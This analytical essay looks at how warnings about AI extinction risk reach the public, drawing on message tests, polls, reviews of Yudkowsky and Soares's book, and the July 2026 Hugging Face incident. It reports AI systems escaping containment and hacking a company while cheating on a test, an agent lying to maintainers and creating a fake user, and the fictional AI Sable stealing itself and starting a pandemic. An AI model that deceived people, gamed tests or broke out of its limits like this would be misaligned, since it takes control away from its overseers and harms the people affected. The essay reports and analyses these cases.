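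Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the possibility that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will then build even better ones. People who imagine steady progress will expect the danger much later than those who expect progress to compound, and will find scenarios of sudden change unrealistic.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence on death. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers found that Americans underestimated how fast infections would multiply, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Campaigners could try the same approach with AI by showing people how quickly it has improved at a familiar task.

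But the bias alone doesn't explain why jobs ranked above extinction. Anybody who underestimates AI's progress should also underestimate how many jobs it will take. The explanation works only if people judge the threat to jobs by what AI can already do and the threat of extinction by what it might do later. That is plausible, but the survey didn't check it. People can also have good reasons to expect slow progress. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had a series of numbers with one correct continuation, whereas nobody knows which curve, if any, AI progress will follow.

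### Whether it concerns me

The last of the three explanations is the self-reference effect, which is that people remember things better when they relate them to themselves. In 1977 psychologists asked people questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word was in large letters, rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described them. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people remembered about twice as many words when they had considered whether the words described them as when they had considered what the words meant. A 1997 review of 129 studies confirmed the effect, but found that thinking about somebody close helps nearly as much.

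These experiments are about memory, and Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond them when they conclude that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They reason that everybody knows what it is to fear for a job or a child, but a takeover by machines is outside anyone's experience. Films show such takeovers, but they make the danger look like entertainment.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention it as a success in moving public opinion. They reply in a footnote that the danger was not abstract in 1983. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a fair reply, although few Americans had been in a bombed city. It also implies that people can respond to a threat to all humanity if they can picture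 it. If so, extinction messages are weak because of how they present the threat, not because of their subject.

Self-reference explains the ranking better than the other two explanations, but some details don't fit it. The people who responded most strongly to messages about jobs were over 65 with grown-up children, and most people of that age have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Many respondents seem to have been thinking of their families or of society in general. Social Change Lab likewise found that concern for others, especially people one feels responsible for, moved Britons to act. That would help campaigners, who could point out that a threat to everyone is also a threat to the people one loves.

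### Reasons that need no defence mechanism

People might rank extinction last because they think it is less likely than losing jobs. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked American voters and AI experts to judge the likelihood and the impact of 18 scenarios separately. Both groups considered existential scenarios much less likely but much worse than economic or ethical ones. A person who thinks this way can reasonably find a warning about jobs more compelling. The voters also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did, which would be surprising if the public refused to face those risks.

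People may also fail to see how extinction differs from other catastrophes. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity might recover from the first war and have a very long future.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked the public a similar question in 2019, but their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of Parfit's 99%. Participants agreed that humanity should try to prevent extinction. But in a large British sample, only about a quarter thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe caused infertility instead of early deaths, and to about three quarters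 when the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would go on to build an extremely good world. The researchers concluded that most people think about the immediate deaths and suffering and don't consider the future unless somebody brings it up.

This might explain why the word "extinction" adds less to a message than campaigners expect. To someone who judges disasters by the number of deaths, one that kills everyone is only a little worse than one that kills most people, and it sounds less likely. A message that describes what humanity would lose may therefore be worth testing. But the study measured moral judgement, not willingness to act, and people who agree that a loss is uniquely bad won't necessarily sign a petition.

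None of these reasons is permanent. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" a message of extinction. Ten months later, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a public post. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that millions of people then learned that people in his field put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Fortune (2026) noted that earlier alarms, including a July open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, had not had the same effect. Engagement during a panic may not last, but it shows that the public can engage with a message of extinction.

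### The strategy of starting close to home

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, which in the United States currently favours the AI industry. In their view, campaigners therefore need to make the public care more about AI, and near-term harms are the easiest place to start. People already worry about work, children and relationships, and they already distrust AI developers (42% think developers don't have the public's interests in mind, against 33% who think they do).

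They expect a campaign about chatbots and children to have effects beyond chatbots, and hope it will win testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that can examine a chatbot for the risk of encouraging suicide has staff, legal powers and habits that it could later use to examine whether a model can copy itself. They compare this to environmentalism, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

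*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a tech entrepreneur, offers a closer precedent. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl. The law that followed, the Online Safety Act, regulates far more than the kind of content she had seen, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another that requires the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

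The British example is good evidence that a law can expand beyond the harm that prompted it, though so far it has expanded to cover other harms to users, not loss of control. The Californian example is weaker evidence, because the law on catastrophic risk may owe little to public anger about chatbots. It followed a tougher bill on the same subject, which the governor had vetoed the year before, and its supporters had argued for it on its own merits.

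The post also compares what people do. In February 2026, about 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest yet, in London. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because signing is much easier than marching. The Pennsylvanians also had a realistic chance of stopping a single building, whereas a march in London can't stop AI development, and research on fear appeals would lead us to expect people to act when they think it will work. The difference in numbers may be due as much to the size of the request as to the subject of extinction.

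Politicians may respond differently to the extinction argument. The same post reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a staff of three, used it to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. A legislator will sit through a half-hour meeting, which allows a fuller explanation than a one-sentence message.

### Winning the wrong remedy

Critics within the movement worry that a campaign about jobs and children will lead to laws that address only those issues. Retraining programs and age limits on chatbots do nothing about an AI system that resists shutdown.

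Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this. They write that campaigns could stop at parental controls, content warnings or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without making any regulator more capable. The industry might also dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. They respond that campaigners must present each harm as a sign of a wider failure and keep pressing for structural reform after the first victories. They call public pressure over everyday harms necessary but not sufficient.

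This is honest, but it doesn't solve the hardest part, which is that voters angry about a child's death have no particular reason to then listen to a technical argument about audits of unreleased models. Choosing near-term demands that also reduce the larger danger would help. Mandatory testing before release does this to some extent, and limits on development would do it more. Some philosophers have proposed going much further, by using the unrest that mass unemployment would cause to win an international ban on frontier AI research. A ban would address both problems, but the plan relies on millions of people losing their work first, and then wanting a ban more than compensation.

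Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, concluded that politicizing AI makes people less ready to mobilize over it. Child safety has support in both American parties, but employment policy has divided them for generations, so jobs, the top-ranked theme in the survey, may be harder to keep out of party conflict.

### Sincerity

Andrew Ng, a longtime skeptic of distant risks, objects to this kind of message testing. In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI, which he says failed with extinction and are moving on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He compares the result to the fear of nuclear power,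 which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of deaths from air pollution. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar charge about earlier tests. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, one of those tests found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. Health departments do it before advising people to get vaccinated, and AI companies do it before advertising. Someone who fears both job loss and extinction doesn't deceive anybody by mentioning job loss first. A campaigner does deceive people if she exaggerates a harm or pretends to care about one. One way to check is to ask whether she would still want the proposed law if the risk of extinction were zero. If she would, a parent who supports her campaign is getting what he was promised. Otherwise, he would have good reason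 to feel used when he found out.

Trippenbach and colleagues don't discuss this objection, though they published their reasoning openly, which suggests they don't mean to trick the public. But most people who see a campaign's advertisements will never read the paper behind them. Campaigners also face a practical risk, because critics already say that extinction warnings are marketing, and they will have a better argument if the movement seems to change its fears to suit the polls.

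A campaign could avoid most of this by stating all its concerns in one message. After focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious recommended a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then describes a recent case of an AI model escaping its test environment, and ends with future catastrophes. It reported that this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so it is unclear whether people would have responded as well without the ending.

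## The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the case for bluntness

Yudkowsky and Soares, two longtime campaigners, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* five weeks before the message test that ranked extinction last. The book is almost entirely about extinction, and it calls for an immediate halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Trippenbach and colleagues thought the public found extinction hard to engage with, while Yudkowsky and Soares thought campaigners had softened the warning so much that few people had heard it.

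### A warning in six words

The title is a conditional claim, and it keeps the "if" that Peter Doocy dropped when he paraphrased Yudkowsky at the White House. It leaves out other conditions, though, so anyone who sees only the cover gets a stronger claim than the one the authors defend. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full claim as applying to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". A superintelligence here is an AI better than every human at almost every mental task.

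*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is written for people new to the subject, with the technical detail and most of the replies to objections on a website. Each chapter opens with a parable, such as one about alien birds that discuss how many stones belong in a nest. The first part of the book explains, mostly through analogies, why a superintelligence would be dangerous. For example, evolution favoured humans who found food, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. An AI might similarly end up wanting things its developers never intended.

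The second part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they compare it to a chess program that will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. The story helps readers picture the danger, which one-sentence messages about extinction don't do. It also gives critics more to doubt, since any detailed story is less likely than the general claim it illustrates.

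The last part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international treaty. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, an international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, about as many as fit in one server. Publishing research into more powerful AI techniques would be illegal, and countries would enforce the rules by threatening to bomb data centres, as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME. These are tasks for governments, but readers can speak up and support politicians who would carry them out.

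### Why the institute chose to be blunt

The book was part of a communications strategy that the authors' organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in 2024. MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and it listed "a short, powerful book" among the things it might produce. The main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. The public mattered because elected officials want to please voters.

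People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for when it was needed. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. First, other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, legislators who only half understood the danger would pass a compromise, but MIRI believed that nothing less than a shutdown would work. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

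Soares made a more psychological argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay MIRI published a few months before the book came out. He argued that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches them to treat the belief as shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but they went no further than saying that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

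The dinner is a good example of pluralistic ignorance, in which each guest hid a worry that the host of the conversation shared. But Soares chose the anecdote and can't name the official. His other main example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had advised the people drafting it to say openly that AI might cause extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both views.

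The claim about shame would be fairly easy to test. An actor could record the same two-minute warning twice, once confidently and once with apologetic laughs and phrases like "I know this sounds crazy", and researchers could play each listener one version, chosen at random. The test would also have to separate confidence from bluntness, because Soares uses "courage" to mean saying everything one believes rather than sounding confident. He accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

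### Bestseller lists and endorsements

The week after the book's publication, Michigan Public (2025) carried an NPR report on Soares's warnings. The book was also on the New York Times bestseller lists of October 5, 2025, for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined. These rankings are weaker evidence of public interest than they sound, because Soares had asked sympathetic readers to pre-order the book to get it onto the lists. They also measure only how the book sold against others that week.

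Soares reported that he and Yudkowsky got few replies when they sought endorsements from celebrities they had no connection with, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. But five of the seven national security professionals they approached gave strong praise, and a sixth gave a qualified statement. Nearly everyone they could reach through a friend of a friend responded well, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church.

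Soares calls this "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger if one speaks bluntly. I think it shows only that blunt talk of extinction doesn't reliably put respected people off, since five of the seven publicly praised the book. Seven is a small number, people are kinder to a friend's friend than to a stranger, and someone can praise a book for raising an important question without accepting its answer. Some members of Congress also praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote the essay, none of them would do so publicly.

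### Critics who answered the argument

Many reviewers admired the book. The Guardian made it a book of the day, and the science editor of The Times found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. Booklist, a magazine for librarians, called it a "fire alarm". Yudkowsky had once argued that AI would never have one. Paul Wood wrote a favourable article in The Spectator.

Kraus's review for the legal website Lawfare is the most careful answer to the argument. He thinks the case depends on three unknowns, including how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, but evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Weaker AI systems might also help to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust, which Kraus considers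 possible but unproven.

He also doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily win. Sable succeeds partly because its makers ignore warning signs and have poor security. With better security, and with other AI models checking its messages for malice, Sable might have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the other models could side with it.

Kraus's last doubt concerns the period before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the story, hardly anyone tests or regulates Sable, and nobody suspects it even after years of plague. He expects visible harms to alarm the public and lead to regulation. Public awareness of the risk grew over the following year, which supports his prediction of alarm but doesn't show that regulation will be strong enough. He concludes that sceptics can't claim to have won the argument either, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

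Other critics were harsher about the reasoning. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to the movement, Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work and its premises not fully explained. Gary Marcus, who had pressed Altman at the 2023 hearing to name his worst fear, thought the situation was worrying but much less so than the authors suggested. New Scientist's reviewer called the argument "fatally flawed" and preferred to spend the effort on problems such as climate change. Giving priority to other problems was also the most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 statement.

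### Critics who answered the authors

*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a review in the New Statesman, is more about Yudkowsky than the book. It describes his childhood, his 661,619-word Harry Potter fan fiction, his admirers and the death of his younger brother in 2004. Watkins writes that Yudkowsky is "not, however, a serious person" and is really writing about his own fear of death. Near the end, Watkins says he can't answer the book's central question, whether AI will one day kill everyone.

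Like Watkins, campaigners who diagnose denial explain a view by the psychology of the people who hold it. Terror management theory has been used to argue that people dismiss the warning because they fear death, and Watkins uses the same fear to explain why Yudkowsky gives it. If the same fear can explain both belief and disbelief, it can't show which is right. Focusing on Yudkowsky himself also led Watkins to make a mistake. Watkins wrote that the book leaves out Yudkowsky's talk of nuclear strikes on data centres, but Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes, not nuclear strikes, and the threat of bombing is still in the book.

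Reviewers for two large American newspapers were also scornful. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Grace Byron's review for the Washington Post, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, said the parables sometimes read like gibberish and the authors sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". But Byron also explained their argument at some length, and mixed reviews like hers were common. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi" but also made a substantive objection, that military strikes to enforce a ban could start a nuclear war that would itself wipe out humanity.

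Transformer's reviewer agreed that AI companies must at some point stop, and complained mainly about the book's prose, calling it smug and painful to read. A reader asked in the comments which of the arguments the reviewer disagreed with. The question was reasonable, but style matters in a book meant to persuade. New Scientist's reviewer rejected the argument but found the book extremely readable, so the quality of the prose is partly a matter of taste.

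MIRI had anticipated part of this problem. In 2024 it wrote that it did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous and hoped to find other people to speak for it. A book with his name first on the cover made that harder, and made it easier for reviewers to portray him as a prophet.

### The October 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The 2023 statement had warned of extinction without proposing a remedy. Because the new one didn't mention extinction, people could sign it out of fear for their jobs, their freedom or their religion.

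A very mixed group signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 other signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted over 50,000. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. At least some signatories, then, wanted something milder than Yudkowsky and Soares did.

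The Future of Life Institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Seventy-three percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, 12% opposed strong regulation, and only 5% supported developing advanced AI as fast as possible.

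Max Tegmark, the institute's president, presented the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who didn't choose the fastest option may have been unsure or wanted something only slightly slower. The poll also comes from an organization that campaigns for the policy, and it measures concern that people expressed when asked. But 64% is a large majority, and respondents rated extinction, loss of human abilities and concentrated power among the strongest reasons not to build such systems. These results don't contradict the message test from the same month, which measured only which warnings people preferred.

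### Certainty

The most common objection to the book's bluntness is that Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than most experts. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. AI researchers' average estimate of the risk in 2023 was 16%. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has helped decide which AI safety projects to fund, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI offers "moral clarity" in a field where most people, including him, are uncertain and confused.

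Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories don't. They could ask Soares the same question, since most experts who take the danger seriously think extinction is much less likely than he does.

MIRI can reply that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it". If Yudkowsky believes the chance is above 99%, he would be dishonest to say 20% just to sound more reasonable. This is a good defence of his candour, but it doesn't make his estimate any better, since someone who thinks the chance is 10% can be just as blunt in saying so.

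### Failed predictions and despair

Forecasters lose more credibility from a failed prediction if they sounded certain. Suppose you think a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic puts the chance of disaster within three years at 1%. If the forecaster says 99% and no disaster happens in that time, the chance that she was right falls from 50% to 1%, because she gave that outcome a 1% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%. If she had said 50%, it would fall only to about 34%, and people would still have reason to listen to her.

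One failed prediction may damage the credibility of every campaigner. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a list of predicted disasters that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, much as Lewis did in 2023. Attention also fades when nothing dramatic follows. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast page from 2026, describes how people went from discussing extinction in 2023 to using chatbots to plan children's birthday parties.

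Yudkowsky and Soares avoid one version of this problem by giving no date. But in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the pair's case can't be tested. All three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection has some force. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, and the top one explodes and kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung is the top. A climber who is still alive after ten rungs has learned only that the first ten were safe. The analogy is a fair argument for caution, but it also means that no amount of safe progress would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much.

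The other worry is that bluntness leads to despair. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote a post, nominally an April Fool's joke, in which he called survival "unattainable" and proposed that humanity die with dignity. The book is more hopeful because it offers a way out, an international treaty. But research on fear appeals suggests that people need to believe a remedy would work before fear moves them to act, and few readers can do much about a treaty. The book also ends with advice on living with the threat. BJGP Life, a website for British family doctors, notes that its authors quote C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing "sensible and human things". This advice may well help a frightened reader, but someone who followed it and did nothing else would look to an outsider much like the Norwegians who knew about climate change and carried on as before.

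Transformer raises a stranger objection, that vivid warnings can attract people to the technology. Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky eagerly before co-founding OpenAI, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. This risk is smaller now that the companies exist and have all the money and publicity they need. One more book about AI's power is unlikely to inspire many new companies.

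### Stating a probability instead

Paul Christiano shows how someone can be blunt without being certain. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* lists him as the speaker on three evenings in Toronto, November 9–11, with Geoffrey Hinton as host and the insurer Manulife as presenting partner. Three and a half years before these lectures, a room of reporters laughed at a similar warning.

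*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), written for Forbes Australia, reported that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano was more exact elsewhere. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first lecture at length, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a podcast interview from the following week, in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen.

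| What might happen | Within | If | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | AI develops as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | One year | No condition stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers race ahead without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | The industry doesn't slow down | About one in three |

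He also defined a takeover as AI systems making the important decisions, with people as unable to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he counted a takeover as a disaster even if they didn't. He said companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people share this view.

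Christiano used a real episode, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had invented one. He said that a Claude agent had posted malicious code on a public website during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent lied to them and created a fake user to support its request. Transformer had criticized the book for using too little evidence of this kind, although less of it existed in 2025.

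Christiano's warning was hard to ignore even though he gave it as estimates. Wells had been reading about AI risk "distractedly", and wrote that the lectures made it feel more real and urgent. But the text under his article's headline overstated the estimates, attributing to a top researcher the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given a takeover roughly even odds if development continued at full speed, and had said that many deaths were reasonably likely if it happened. Even if that meant a 70% chance, the chance of both would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. He had also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely cause can still have a probability below 50%.

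Low probabilities carry a different risk because they can reassure people, as the appeal to experts may have done in the AI Impacts experiment. A speaker who believes 5% should still say so, and then explain why 5% is too high. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports another awkward admission, that no single current method is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. A campaigner trying only to reassure people, or only to frighten them, probably would not have volunteered both this and the 10%.

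### Whether the book changed anything

Soares wrote before publication that, if the launch went well, there was "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and neighbours would take extinction from AI seriously by the end of 2025. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, more Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction in December 2025 than in April 2024. The book came out between the two surveys, but the same period also saw much better AI models, heavy coverage of suicides linked to chatbots and the statement on superintelligence, so the surveys can't show whether the book contributed to the rise. The Future of Life Institute's poll began 13 days after the book's publication and wasn't repeated, so it can't show a change in opinion.

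To separate the book's effect from that of the news, researchers could survey 2,000 people, post free copies to a random half and survey everyone again six months later. If 30% of those who got a copy read it, and reading it raised their estimate of extinction risk by 5 percentage points, the average estimate in that half would rise by 1.5 points more than in the other half. Dividing 1.5 by 0.3 gives the effect on readers. People's estimates vary so widely that a 1.5-point gap could easily be chance with 2,000 people, so the study would probably need many more participants. A cheaper method would be to compare countries, since translations come out at different times. If concern rose in each country soon after its edition appeared, the book would be a likely cause.

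Nobody seems to have published either kind of study. The Harvard survey tested a talk by Soares, not the book's effect on the country. The October message test is a little more informative about the general public. Extinction still came last while the book was on sale and widely reviewed, so any early effect on what Americans found compelling was too small to change the order.

The largest burst of attention came a year later, when employees of Anthropic warned that the systems they were building could kill billions of people. Newport describes "a tsunami of media attention" in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, though he thinks they were wrong about what their company can build. They were as blunt as Soares, and they were also insiders. The book may or may not have made journalists more willing to listen to them.

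Polls are also an indirect test of MIRI's strategy, because it was aimed mainly at policymakers. A better test would be to count how many members of Congress spoke publicly about extinction from AI in each month before and after September 2025, and to ask those who started what changed their minds. Some would name the book, and interviewers could ask those who had praised it privately why they waited to speak publicly.

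## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what it did to the warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares's book included an invented story about an AI that escaped from its makers. Ten months after the book came out, a much less harmful version of that story happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier, before it knew whose models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. It was a partial loss of control, since the models acted against their developer's wishes but people could still stop them.

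### What people took the incident to mean

Journalists disagreed about what kind of event this was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented it mainly as a cybersecurity story about models that can carry out complex attacks, particularly when their developer removes the usual safeguards. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle described it more dramatically in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Booth wrote in TIME that observers considered it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

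OpenAI's description of the incident shifted slightly. On July 21 it called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and argued that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "an important moment for AI safety". The remedy depends on how the problem is described. A cybersecurity problem calls for better tools for defenders, which OpenAI sells, while a safety problem, in which a leading developer couldn't contain its own models, calls for stronger containment, outside inspection or perhaps a halt.

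Other people also drew lessons that suited what they already believed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting openly available models, said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and everyone needed broad access to AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that lobbyists had weakened his AI safety bill, so that OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone about the incident. California and New York require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

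People who work on safety disagreed about what the incident showed. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure" and that this one had never been properly sealed. By her account, OpenAI had failed at ordinary engineering. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, agreed that containment should improve but thought that even the best practices might not be good enough for future systems. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for deception, likewise asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Both views could be right, because the failure of a poorly secured test environment is little evidence of whether a well-secured one would contain a more capable model.

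The incident was hard to assess, partly because the public knew so little about it. Several experts told Booth they couldn't judge how severe it was without knowing how long the models had run or what instructions they had received. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about it at a round table. OpenAI later published more details and brought in two outside research groups to assess the models' behaviour.

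None of these people laughed or treated the incident as a story about jobs. They were mostly specialists, so they aren't a representative sample, but sounding like science fiction no longer seemed to make people dismiss the story. A reporter for Fortune (2026) printed Hugging Face's 23-page account and compared it to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". She meant that the true story was outrageous, whereas in 2023 a similar comparison would have been a reason to stop reading.

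### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious, an American research firm, happened to be testing messages about AI that summer. It held focus groups on July 28 and 29, and again on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script.

The script began with problems people already recognized, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024.

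For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with participants no longer seeing warnings of future catastrophes as implausible scaremongering.

They still had reservations about what to do. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits America accepted, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

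In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may matter more to campaigners than the change between rounds. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, and stronger controls on chip exports. Several of these address loss of control directly, so campaigners may not need to persuade everyone that extinction is possible before asking for such laws. This partly answers the worry that people who don't accept the warning will support only remedies for present harms. But it is easy to approve of an off switch when somebody describes one, and opponents will point out drawbacks that the script left out.

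### What else changed between the rounds

Engagious credits the incident with making catastrophe plausible, but it changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to object. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't feel any dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new claim scored much better, especially among liberals. Listeners who agree with the first half of a script may be more willing to believe the second half.

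Engagious's summary doesn't give the size of the groups or any scores. Suppose each group had eight members, so that each round included 16 conservatives. If five of them found the danger plausible in the first round and ten in the second, the share would have doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. Even that figure is too low, because the calculation treats the participants as independent. People in a focus group hear one another, and one person's horror can spread as calm did in the smoke experiment.

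Engagious doesn't name the client who paid for the work either. It tested a "pro-safety" script against an "opposition" script that promised miracles in health and food production. Participants didn't believe many of those promises. The labels suggest that the client wants AI regulated. Such a client would still want accurate results for its own use, but would have more reason to share encouraging ones.

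A proper experiment would be fairly cheap. To see which change mattered, researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to four versions of the script, with either the executives' warnings or the incident, and with or without the line about Hollywood. A fifth version, about criminals hacking the same company, would show whether any alarming story about computers works as well.

### Why one example can outweigh many arguments

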